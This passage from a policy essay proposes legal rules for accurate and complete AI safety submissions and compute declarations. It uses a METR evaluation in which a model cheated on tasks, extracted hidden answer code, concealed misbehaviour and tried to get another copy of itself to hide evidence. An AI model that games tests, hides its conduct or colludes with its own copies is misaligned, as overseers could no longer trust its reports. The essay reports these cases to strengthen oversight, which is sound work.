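British financial regulators already have a short rule that separates facts from judgments. Under *SUP 15.6 Inaccurate, false or misleading information*, a rule of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), firms must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information they supply is factually accurate. Estimates and judgments must instead be "fairly and properly based after appropriate enquiries". An AI law could combine the two approaches:

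> Every statement of fact in a submission must be true. Every inference and forecast must be the developer's honest opinion, rest on reasonable enquiry, and come with the main evidence for and against it.

### What a complete capability report contains

The FCA's rule defines completeness in general terms, as including anything of which the regulator "would reasonably expect notice". This works for banks because they have dealt with their regulators for decades and have a good idea of what those regulators expect. AI developers don't have that experience, so they also need a list of what to include.

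The best available model is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI can help people make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They designed the standard for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and they warn that meeting it isn't enough for other kinds of study. They also say that most of it would extend easily to cyberattacks. A legal list for capability reports, drawn largely from their criteria, might require:

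- the exact version of the model, and the safeguards active during each test
- every test in the category, including abandoned ones, with the number of runs and the spread of results
- the scoring rule, and the result under any reasonable alternative that would change the conclusion
- results with and without safeguards
- the time, money and techniques the developer used to draw out the model's abilities, and what it left untried
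- the performance of human experts or novices on the same test, or the reason for having no such comparison
- the score that would have caused concern, and whether the developer chose it before or after seeing the results
- the time between the last important result and the decision to release
- unresolved disagreements about what the results mean

When a developer chose its danger threshold matters, though it is easy to overlook. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' sample answers, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. If the model then scores 63%, the developer has to explain the result. It could avoid doing so if it were free to set the threshold at 65% after seeing the score.

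The time a developer allows for interpreting results matters for a similar reason. A developer that received its results on Monday and released the model on Tuesday may have reported every number correctly, but an official would be right to question how carefully anyone had examined them.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains why a regulator needs results both with and without safeguards. A model that refuses every dangerous request may look harmless, but a user may get round the refusals, or a thief may steal the model and remove them. Results without safeguards show how dangerous the model would then be. Those results alone don't show whether the safeguards work, so the regulator also needs results with safeguards to judge whether a dangerous model is safe to offer through a controlled online service.

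At the time, few developers reported results both with and without safeguards. Google published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, although customers could remove the safeguards from some versions by retraining them. Anthropic published results for Claude 3 and 3.5 only without safeguards, using a "low-refusal" version without defining how low. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Practice may have improved since these older models, but "without safeguards" still lacks a clear definition. Meta described some tests as "without guardrails" even though the models still refused requests. The law should define a test without safeguards as one on a model that attempts whatever the tester asks.

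Dissent is the hardest item to define. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court said that a company need not mention a single junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved the practice. The dissenter's status and expertise matter, as does the other advice available. This approach is sensible, but seniority is a worse guide in an AI company, where the junior engineer who ran the test may be the only person who has read the transcripts. A workable rule would require the developer to report any unresolved written objection to a conclusion in the report from someone who ran or reviewed the test.

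The developer also won't be able to get some information, such as the secret questions in an outside evaluator's test. In *Inaccurate, False or Misleading Information*, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, requires a firm that can't get information to tell the regulator that the scope of its information is, or may be, limited.

McCaslin and colleagues' drafting method is also worth copying. They replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how developers made a test, with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. They count only what is in the report itself, so a developer can't satisfy a criterion with a fact published elsewhere. They had five people grade two recent reports with a draft of the standard, then clarified the wording. A regulator should run the same trial on its own form before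 anyone faces a penalty over it. The work for developers should be modest, since many of the criteria take only a few sentences to meet.

A report can meet all of McCaslin and colleagues' criteria and still describe very poor tests. They acknowledge that they assess the reporting, not the tests or the conclusions. That limit is reasonable for a completeness duty, because an official can't tell that a test is bad until the developer has described it.

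### What a safety case needs besides test results

A safety case has to contain the argument as well as the evidence. Buhl and colleagues would have the developer state its assumptions and its confidence in each claim, which would help an official decide where to look first. It would also make dishonesty easier to prove, because a developer that writes "90% confident" while putting the odds at 50% in its internal documents has misstated its own opinion.

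*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. To argue that an aircraft is safe, aerospace engineers rely on decisions made throughout its design as well as on the test aircraft not crashing. Without that design history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided.

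A complete submission should disclose any training that affects how far its evidence can be trusted. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was partly reassured about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had avoided training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. If a developer cited a model's reasoning as evidence of good behaviour without disclosing that it had trained the model to make that reasoning look good, it would be omitting the most important fact about its evidence, which no list of test results would reveal.

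The contents list will always miss something, so the drafter also needs a general duty:

> A submission must contain every item on the list and any other information a reasonable official would consider important in deciding what to do next.

The last five words are there because an official who does not grant licences must still decide whether to demand logs or ask for another test.

### How materiality prevents a flood

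Without a materiality limit, a completeness duty would overwhelm the regulator with routine test runs. The Supreme Court said in *Omnicare* that Congress wanted investors to have "better, not just more, information", and officials should have the same.

A materiality standard works best if the law requires different amounts of detail for different kinds of information. Every test gets one row in a table, giving its name, the model version, the number of runs and the result. If a developer ran 60 tests 100 times each, the table has only 60 rows, and an official can read it quickly. The developer describes only the material results in full, but keeps the logs and produces them on request.

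The table also helps officials see patterns in results that are unimportant individually. A developer with three ambiguous results from 40 tests might honestly regard each of the three as trivial, but an official who sees them in adjacent rows may notice that all three involved the same kind of attack. The law should therefore judge whether omissions are material both individually and together.

The developer will still have to decide what is material, so the test should be objective, as it was at North Anna and in *Omnicare*. A developer then couldn't excuse an omission by saying that it thought the result unimportant. The law could also treat some results as automatically material, including any score above the developer's own danger threshold, any result that the developer discarded after seeing it, and any evasion of monitoring.

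A short summary at the front, with the worst material results in it, would deal with the developer that discloses everything on page 312.

### Strict liability, carelessness or knowledge

The choice of fault standard matters less once the law separates facts from judgments. An opinion must already have a reasonable basis, so it is a breach only if it is careless. The standard still matters for facts that are wrong or missing.

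There is a good case for strict liability here, because the developer holds the logs and can check a figure before submitting it, whereas the official can't. In the *Omnicare* example, a chief executive who states as fact that her company's televisions have the highest resolution has made an untrue statement even if she didn't know that a rival had surpassed them last month.

Developers are often under time pressure when they write the software that runs and scores their tests, and that software has bugs. Strict liability for every bug would encourage developers to write defensive reports, unless the regulator could cite small errors without imposing a fine, as the nuclear regulator does.

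The British rule is a negligence standard because it requires reasonable steps, not perfection. Britain has a separate criminal offence for the more serious conduct of knowingly or recklessly misleading the financial regulators.

A knowledge standard on its own is the worst option. It rewards managers for not asking questions, and it is hard to apply to a company whose knowledge is spread among hundreds of people. For example, the security team may know about six attempts to evade monitoring while the person writing the report doesn't. American courts disagree about whether a company "knows" something when no single employee has all the relevant information. If a legislature insists on a knowledge standard, it should at least treat a developer as knowing whatever the staff who ran its tests know.

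Under most AI laws, carelessness should probably be enough for ordinary penalties, while the most serious ones should require knowledge or recklessness. The duty to correct should apply regardless of fault. The developer should also have to prove that it took reasonable steps, as it does under a typical good-faith exception, because it holds all the evidence about what it did. The law can make this more predictable by requiring, at a minimum, that someone who didn't write the report compare it with the full list of test runs.

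### When the duty to correct begins

What triggers the duty to correct a submission matters more than the deadline. If the duty begins only when a company has identified a significant problem, as under the nuclear notification rule, the company can postpone it by investigating slowly. Under the PRA's rule, the duty begins earlier, when a firm has information that reasonably suggests it "may have" provided something false, misleading, incomplete or inaccurate. An engineer's message that the scoring script looks wrong would normally be enough to trigger that duty.

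An early trigger means the developer won't yet know the right answer, so the law should set two deadlines. The developer could have five business days to warn the regulator that a figure may be unreliable, the period Novartis promised the FDA after the Zolgensma affair. It could then have 30 days to submit the corrected figure or explain why it needs longer. Both periods could be adjusted. If an official is about to make a decision, the warning should arrive within a day or two, because at that point the official only needs to know not to rely on the figure.

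The early trigger should apply only to material errors, so that regulators do not receive warnings about trivial ones such as misspelled file names. Developers can report those in the next regular update.

A report that was right when written but has gone out of date needs another trigger, because no one has made a mistake. The obvious one is a change to the model or its safeguards beyond what the safety case allowed for. A failed forecast could be another. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to predict how well models will do on a test in the near future. If a developer predicts that no model will exceed 50% within six months, and one scores 70% in that time, the developer's understanding of the risk was wrong and it should revisit the report. Developers might respond by predicting very wide ranges, but a range of 10% to 95% would at least show the regulator how little they know.

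Developers should send corrections to everyone who received the original. A corrected public report should show the old figure beside the new one so that readers can tell it changed.

### Redacting for the public without withholding from the regulator

Publishing some details of a safety test would help people who want to cause harm. A report on biological weapons might name a pathogen or describe a laboratory technique, and a report on cyberattacks might contain an unpatched security flaw. Companies also have trade secrets. These are good reasons to remove details from the public version, but generally not to withhold them from the regulator.

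McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. Bowen and colleagues would have companies share detailed methods and results with government bodies when security prevents full publication. A legal duty can go further and require developers to send the regulator the full version on the day the public version appears. If the regulator can't store the most dangerous material securely, its staff can read it at the developer's offices or ask a security agency to do so.

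The public version must still be accurate after redaction. A developer may remove the method the model used to break into the simulated power company, but if it removes the whole test, the remaining nine tests will mislead readers. McCaslin and colleagues' sample redaction hides the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps, but a reader can still see what the model had to do, how much detail the answer contained and that the question was of about average difficulty. The developer should mark each cut visibly and give the reason in a word or two, such as "security" or "trade secret".

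Confidentiality agreements can let a developer control an evaluator's conclusions as well as protect its own secrets. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A statute should state that no such agreement can limit what the regulator receives.

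### One evaluation, two reports

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, is a good test of these rules because one set of data produced three very different estimates. METR tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon" on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time, not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

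The trouble was that the model cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test or used strategies the task had ruled out. Suppose a developer had to report this evaluation to a regulator and wanted to look good. It might write the following, which is invented and is not something OpenAI submitted:

> METR, an independent evaluator, tested the model on long software tasks. Using its standard method, it estimated a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, roughly level with the existing model Claude Opus 4.6. METR does not believe the model would enable fully automated AI research and development.

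METR's post and Transformer's comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 support every sentence. A complete report from the same data would look more like this, with the developer filling in the brackets from its records and METR's:

> METR tested [model version] with [safeguards on or off] and classed [number] of [number] attempts as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It believes that prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. The time horizon estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts. Under its standard rule they are failures, and the estimate is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), because several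 informative long tasks then have no data. If they count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, well outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. METR believes that the model's software and research abilities are not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It bases this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which we supplied and attach here. [Our own conclusion, the reasons for it, and any unresolved objections from our staff.] METR's observations, and incidents we shared with it, showed the model concealing misbehaviour. In some incidents, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR also found that the model reasoned about the test environment. Our communications and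 legal team reviewed and approved METR's public post.

The complete version is several times as long but would still fit on a page. An official who sees an interval running from less than two working days to more than five working years will know immediately that the 71-hour figure is nearly useless.

Most obviously, the short version omits the cheating. The developer's best defence would be that it used METR's own standard rule. That defence would probably succeed against a ban on false statements, but it should fail against a ban on misleading ones, because METR itself declined to endorse the number. A list of required contents that included the confidence interval, the discarded-data result and the alternative scoring would make the argument unnecessary, because the report lacks all three.

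The last sentence of the short version is misleading in a less obvious way. METR's opinion about automated research rests partly on scores that OpenAI supplied, but because it comes straight after the 11.3-hour estimate, it appears to rest on that estimate. Leaving out the scores is the kind of omission that *Omnicare* covers, because they are part of the basis for an opinion. The omission is material because an official who knew about the scores would ask to see them.

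A developer trying to impress customers could mislead them just as badly with the 270-hour figure, which Transformer equates to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Neither extreme is obviously right, because a model that cheats or refuses hasn't shown whether it can do the task. METR's standard rule counts cheating as a failure, while OpenAI's rule for Astra counted refusals as successes. Both rules are reasonable, so an official needs to know which one produced the number.

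The choice of fault standard would hardly matter in this case. METR put all three estimates in the summary of its post, so anyone who found the 11.3-hour estimate there would know about the others. The correction duty could matter more. METR can exclude only the cheating it detects, and any cheating it missed counts as success, so the 11.3-hour estimate might be too high. If METR later told the developer that it had found more cheating, the developer would have five business days to warn the regulator.

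The official can't tell from the complete report how capable the model is, and a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. But the official would know that this measurement had failed and could ask for tasks that are harder to cheat on, while a reader of the short version would probably move on without asking for them.

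## Setting the standard for compute declarations

A compute declaration consists mostly of one number, the total operations used to develop a model. The developer estimates this total from other records rather than counting the operations directly, and decides which parts of the model's development to include. Because the total can determine whether the developer has any safety duties at all, the law has to specify how to calculate it.

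### Estimating from the chips

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed they actually achieved (their utilisation), and by the length of training in seconds. Suppose a developer trains a model on 25,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 40%:

25,000 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 7.7×10^25 FLOP

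The developer can take the number of chips and their peak speed from the cluster's specifications, and the dates from its logs, but utilisation is harder to determine. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, puts it between 20% and 60% for most language models. In this example, that range would give totals from 3.8×10^25 to 1.2×10^26 FLOP, so a developer that guessed its utilisation could declare a total on either side of California's threshold of 10^26.

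The law should also define utilisation. Common monitoring tools measure how much of the time a chip is busy, which can be nearly 100% while the chip performs less than half the operations it could. Peak speed depends on the number format, because chips typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The developer has to use the same peak speed to measure utilisation and to calculate total compute, or the total may be wrong by a factor of two.

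The method's main advantage is that it captures everything the chips did, whatever the training technique. But it can't separate techniques that ran on the same chips, and it misses work on chips the developer can't monitor, such as those running another company's model.

### Estimating from the model

The other method starts from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its tokens, the words or parts of words it learned from. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the total is about six times the parameters times the tokens. Running text through the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If the developer's model has 400 billion parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, the result is almost the same as before:

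6 × 4×10^11 × 3.2×10^13 ≈ 7.7×10^25 FLOP

To support this figure, the developer needs a description of the model's architecture and a count of tokens for each stage of training. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, so counting all of them would overstate the total. The size of the dataset can also understate the number of training tokens, because a model may train on the same data more than once. In one example from the European Commission (2025), a model went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the token count for the formula is about 10 trillion. Long texts require extra operations that the formula ignores, but for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B this made a difference of only about 6%.

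The formula can greatly undercount the computing used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. Producing the attempts may take far more computing than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. It used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A developer that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computing.

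Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators apply the threshold to the geometric mean of the two. But an annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. If the estimates were 8×10^25 and 1.3×10^26, the geometric mean would be just above California's threshold and the harmonic mean just below it.

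A simpler rule would presume that a developer is covered if either estimate crosses the threshold, and let the developer explain why the higher estimate is wrong. That explanation would be more useful to an official than an average of the two.

### How an omission changes the developer's legal status

Both methods put the example developer at 7.7×10^25 FLOP, below California's threshold of 10^26. The true figure would have to be about 30% higher to reach the threshold. The developer's honest best estimate is therefore that it falls below the threshold, though it can't be certain.

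Now suppose the developer spent another 3×10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning before releasing the model, and left this out of its declaration. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

| What the developer counts | FLOP | Position under SB 53 |
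|---|---|---|
| Original training run, either method | 7.7×10^25 | Below the threshold |
| Original run, if the estimate is 30% too low | 1.0×10^26 | At the threshold |
| Original run and reinforcement learning | 1.07×10^26 | Above the threshold |

The developer could check every multiplication and still be wrong about its legal status. Comparing the two methods wouldn't reveal the error either, because both estimates cover the same 90 days. To find it, an official would have to ask what the chips were used for afterwards. At the same speed, the reinforcement learning would have occupied the whole cluster for another 35 days.

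SB 53's publication and reporting duties apply only above the threshold. The law doesn't require a compute declaration, so the developer may never have to show anyone its calculation. In the EU, the same omission would make the declared figure wrong but wouldn't change the developer's status, because both totals are far above the 10^25 threshold.

SB 53 covers a company that has begun training a model and intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold. If the developer planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it was a frontier developer on the first day of training, and it can't avoid the law by saying that the reinforcement learning came later.

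### What the EU counts

The European Commission's guidelines are much more detailed than the American texts. Their general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission also gives examples of what to include and what to leave out.

| Computing spent on | EU guidelines | SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
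| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and red-teaming | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | Need not count | Not mentioned |
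| Training a "parent" model that this model learns from | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is material that an AI model produces for training. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used for all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave out most synthetic data because developers can reuse it for other models and the compute used for any one sample is hard to determine. But their approach would let a developer move a growing part of its work outside the total.

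Choices like this can matter far more than arithmetic errors. Erben and colleagues consider how to count the compute for a model built from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines the total would be 10^26, because a developer has to include the training behind all the combined models. In their main text, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest, which gives 10^25. They acknowledge that developers might exploit this rule, but they have seen no evidence that this would become common.

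The European Commission lets developers use any method to estimate compute, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The 30% margin is reasonable before training finishes, when the figure is partly a prediction, but there is less reason for it once the developer has complete records.

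However, the wording lets a developer that believes it used 1.1×10^25 FLOP report 9×10^24, which is below the EU's threshold, and say that the true figure was within 30% of the reported one. The Commission surely didn't intend this. A law should require the developer's best estimate and ask for the range of error separately, so that the margin allows for honest mistakes but not deliberate underreporting.

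An exemption for small items should not apply if the omitted items could take the total over a threshold. To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would generally excuse developers from detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute. A developer that used 8.5×10^25 FLOP for original training and 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning could then declare a total below California's threshold, even though its true total was 1.05×10^26.

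### How American texts treat later training

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows why the total should be cumulative. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations. The example developer could have argued that neither test applied, because its original run was too small and its later training, although exactly 3×10^25 operations, didn't start from a covered model.

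SB 53 closes this gap by adding together the compute used in each stage. The House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act does the same, but its drafting is careless. The introduced text prints the threshold as "10✖26", or 260 operations, though Congress would presumably correct this to 10^26. The bill also counts compute used for any other "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed. A developer that invented a new kind of later training could argue that it had changed the model but not its deployment. "Any later training that changes the model's parameters" would be clearer than "substantial modification".

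The bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, so more of these models may fall below a fixed threshold. The Under Secretary would have to consider these improvements but could respond only by leaving the threshold unchanged.

A different company may also do the later training. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, in the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 7.7×10^25 is about 2.6×10^25, so a company that did the reinforcement learning in the example would take on those duties. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would instead have it add its own compute to the original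 developer's, which it can do only if it knows the original figure.

### The 2024 federal proposal

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a national reporting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on advanced models and large computing clusters and to answer the bureau's questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*.

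The proposal was based mainly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Defense Production Act. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Asking about both models and clusters was a good idea, because an official could have compared the training a developer declared with the clusters it had. But the executive order set the reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 FLOP per second of theoretical capacity. The cluster in the example has a quarter of that capacity, yet it could cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold for models in about four months. A cluster rule meant to help find unreported models should use a lower threshold.

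### Wording the declaration

The distinction between facts and judgments works well here. The number of chips, the dates and the list of training stages are facts. Utilisation may be a measurement or an estimate, and the total is nearly always an estimate. A suitable rule might be:

A developer must declare its best estimate of all the compute used to train the model, state the likely range of error, and give a separate figure for each stage of training. It must also list any compute it left out and estimate the size of each omission.

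Under this rule, the example developer would be in breach because it left a stage off the list, and nobody would have to argue about whether 7.7×10^25 was a reasonable estimate. Strict liability would be fair for the list of stages, but the estimates need only be made honestly and on a proper basis. An official would also learn more from the range of error than from the two significant figures in the EU's form. With a 30% margin, the true total behind a precise-looking figure of 7.7×10^25 could be anywhere from 5.4×10^25 to 1.0×10^26.

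The declaration also has to arrive at a useful time. The EU's two-week notice period can start before training does, because it runs from when a developer knows that its model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins, because by then they have tested the design on a smaller scale and reserved the chips. They recommend a first notice around that time, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final. The final notice matters most for reinforcement learning, because the compute used for it may grow after the developer files its first figure.

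Some developers may start updating their models continuously rather than training them in separate runs. They would need to keep a running total of compute and report when it crosses a threshold, because there would be no final day on which to count it.

### Correct and complete: lessons from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors learned in the early 1990s that checking a declaration doesn't reveal what is missing from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries which have renounced nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them. Each country declares its material and facilities, and for years inspectors mainly checked that the declared material was where it should be.

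Iraq passed these checks. Inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, and accounted for the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections didn't cover.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so more than once, and satellite images suggested that it was hiding two waste sites. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

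The IAEA now asks whether a country's declaration is both correct and complete. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places.

If a developer reports its original training run but omits its reinforcement learning, its declaration may be correct but incomplete, as Iraq's was. The North Korean case is more encouraging because physical evidence contradicted the declaration, but AI training leaves less evidence. Inspectors can find traces of uranium and plutonium years later, whereas a chip shows no sign of which model it trained last month. Chips can also switch quickly between training a model and serving customers, so finding a large cluster proves little about its use.

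Nuclear inspectors compare the material entering a plant with the material leaving it and ask about any difference. This practice would transfer well to AI. A regulator could require developers with large clusters to account for their chip time each quarter, divided between training each model, serving customers, research and idle time. The example developer would have to assign its 35 days of reinforcement learning to one of these categories. Reporting them as time spent serving customers would be a specific false statement, which is easier to prove than an omission.

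### What could reveal an undeclared training run?

An official looking for an undeclared run can start by identifying the few companies with enough chips to carry one out. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large clusters from public reports, mandatory disclosures, chip sales, electricity use and satellite images. They also suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. These measures would mainly help to find companies that have reported nothing, and would do little to show that a known developer had understated one model's total. The EU would also need help from other governments, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

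An official could also compare a model's performance with its declared compute. Models trained with more compute usually do better on standard tests, so the official could ask why a model does much better than its declaration would predict. But better data or a more efficient training method could have the same effect. This check might expose a developer that had declared a tenth of its true total, but probably not one that had left out 3×10^25 FLOP from a total of 1.07×10^26. It also requires access to the model, which the regulator may not have if the developer uses it only internally.

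The proposed test for comparing the hardware and model estimates is just as coarse. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of a breach, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. They acknowledge that such comparisons can't reliably detect fraud, because the developer supplies the information for both estimates. Researchers have proposed chips that record their own activity for inspectors, which would make deception much harder, but the technology isn't available yet.

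For now, the person most likely to reveal a missing stage may be an employee who worked on it. SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell relevant staff about their whistleblower rights, but a developer that thinks it is below the threshold won't send that notice. California's general whistleblower law should still protect an employee in the state who has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53, as Kodama and Chen explain. The employee is more likely to recognise the breach if the law is clear that reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold.

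## Covering supplied inputs and contractor material

Much of what a developer reports to a regulator comes from other companies. A developer may rent chips from a cloud provider, buy training data, pay an outside firm to test its model, or start from a model that someone else trained. A supplied input is any data, test result, model, record or analysis that a developer takes from someone else and relies on in a submission. If the input is wrong, the submission is wrong too, and the law has to specify who is responsible for the error.

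### What a developer can check

| Supplied input | What the developer can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outside test results | The number of attempts, if the model ran on its own servers | Secret questions and answer keys |
| Test environment | Whether the machines can reach the internet | That nobody changes the settings after the check |
| Description of training data | Samples of the data, and searches for banned material | Where the vendor got the data and what it removed |
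| Cloud usage records | The bill, against its own records of training jobs | The cloud company's metering |
| Base model from another developer | How the model behaves | How the other developer trained it, and with how much compute |
| Analysis written by an AI system | Each figure and quotation, against its source | That the system missed nothing in material no person has read |

Cloud records are among the easiest inputs to check, because the developer can compare them with its own records. A training run on 25,000 chips for 90 days should appear on the bill as 54 million chip-hours. If the bill shows 75 million, the developer has to explain the equivalent of another 35 days of computing on those chips. The bill records only hours, so the developer can't use it to check how much of the chips' capacity the run used.

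Training data is harder to check. A developer might claim in its safety case that a model has little knowledge of dangerous pathogens because a vendor removed the relevant papers from its training data. The developer can search the data for those papers by title, but it may miss a textbook that paraphrases them.

### Building on another company's model

A company that modifies someone else's model may know very little about how the original developer made it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call the original company the upstream developer and the company that modifies its model the downstream developer. They point out that a downstream developer that lacks information about the underlying model may be unable to identify the risks it has created. An upstream developer also can't predict every modification to its model.

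They consider regulating downstream developers directly, making upstream developers guard against dangerous modifications, or relying on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law. They expect rules for upstream developers to be necessary, and would add rules for downstream developers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Under SB 53, a company that retrains someone else's model can't work out its total compute without the original developer's figure. The law should require upstream developers to supply such figures to any company that needs them for a submission, and make them responsible for the figures' accuracy.

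The downstream developer should then attribute the figure: "The original developer told us on 3 March that it used 7.7×10^25 FLOP." That sentence is true even if the figure is wrong, and an official can see from it whom to ask. Attribution shouldn't protect a company that had reason to doubt what it was told or could easily have checked it. If the upstream developer is abroad and doesn't reply, the downstream developer should say so and give its own estimate.

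### Analysis written by AI systems

Developers can use AI systems to read test logs, score answers and draft reports. Only the developer can be held responsible for this analysis, because an AI system can't pay a fine and its vendor is unlikely to vouch for every sentence the system writes.

Courts have already faced a simple version of the problem. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI for assistance, but he held them responsible for the accuracy of what they filed.

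Unlike a lawyer, who can look up each case in a brief, a developer's staff can't read every transcript from thousands of long tests. If an AI system reads them and reports no attempts to evade monitoring, the developer needs to know how often the system misses such attempts. The developer could plant 50 known examples among the transcripts and count how many the system finds. If the system finds 45, the developer should report in the submission that it missed one in ten of the planted examples.

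The submission should also disclose whether the model under assessment or a closely related one did the analysis. METR described incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence, so a developer shouldn't rely on a model to report its own misbehaviour.

AI-written analysis makes a knowledge standard even weaker. If an AI system omits the tenth cyberattack test while drafting a report, and nobody compares the draft with the logs, no person knows that the report is incomplete. The law should treat whatever an AI system writes in a submission as the developer's own statement.

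### Who should answer for a supplier's mistake?

The simplest rule makes the developer fully responsible for everything it submits, whoever produced it. The nuclear rule that information must be "complete and accurate" works this way. The regulator deals with only one company, which chose its suppliers and can negotiate terms with them. But the rule is harsh on a developer that had no way to find a supplier's error.

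A reasonable-checks rule makes the developer liable only if it failed to check what a careful company would have checked. SB 53's good-faith exemption comes close to this. Such a rule is fairer, but it could reward a developer for hiring testers who share very little, because the developer could then argue that it had nothing to check.

Direct supplier liability lets the regulator pursue the supplier as well as the developer. It matters most when a supplier lies to an honest developer. But small testing firms may charge more or turn down the work if a mistake could bankrupt them.

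Section 11 of the US Securities Act combines these rules. A company selling shares is responsible for its whole registration statement, including the parts its accountants certified. Its directors have a defence if they investigated reasonably, and the accountants' parts require less investigation. The accountants are directly liable to investors for what they certified, and the company needs their written consent to name them.

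### Nuclear contractors

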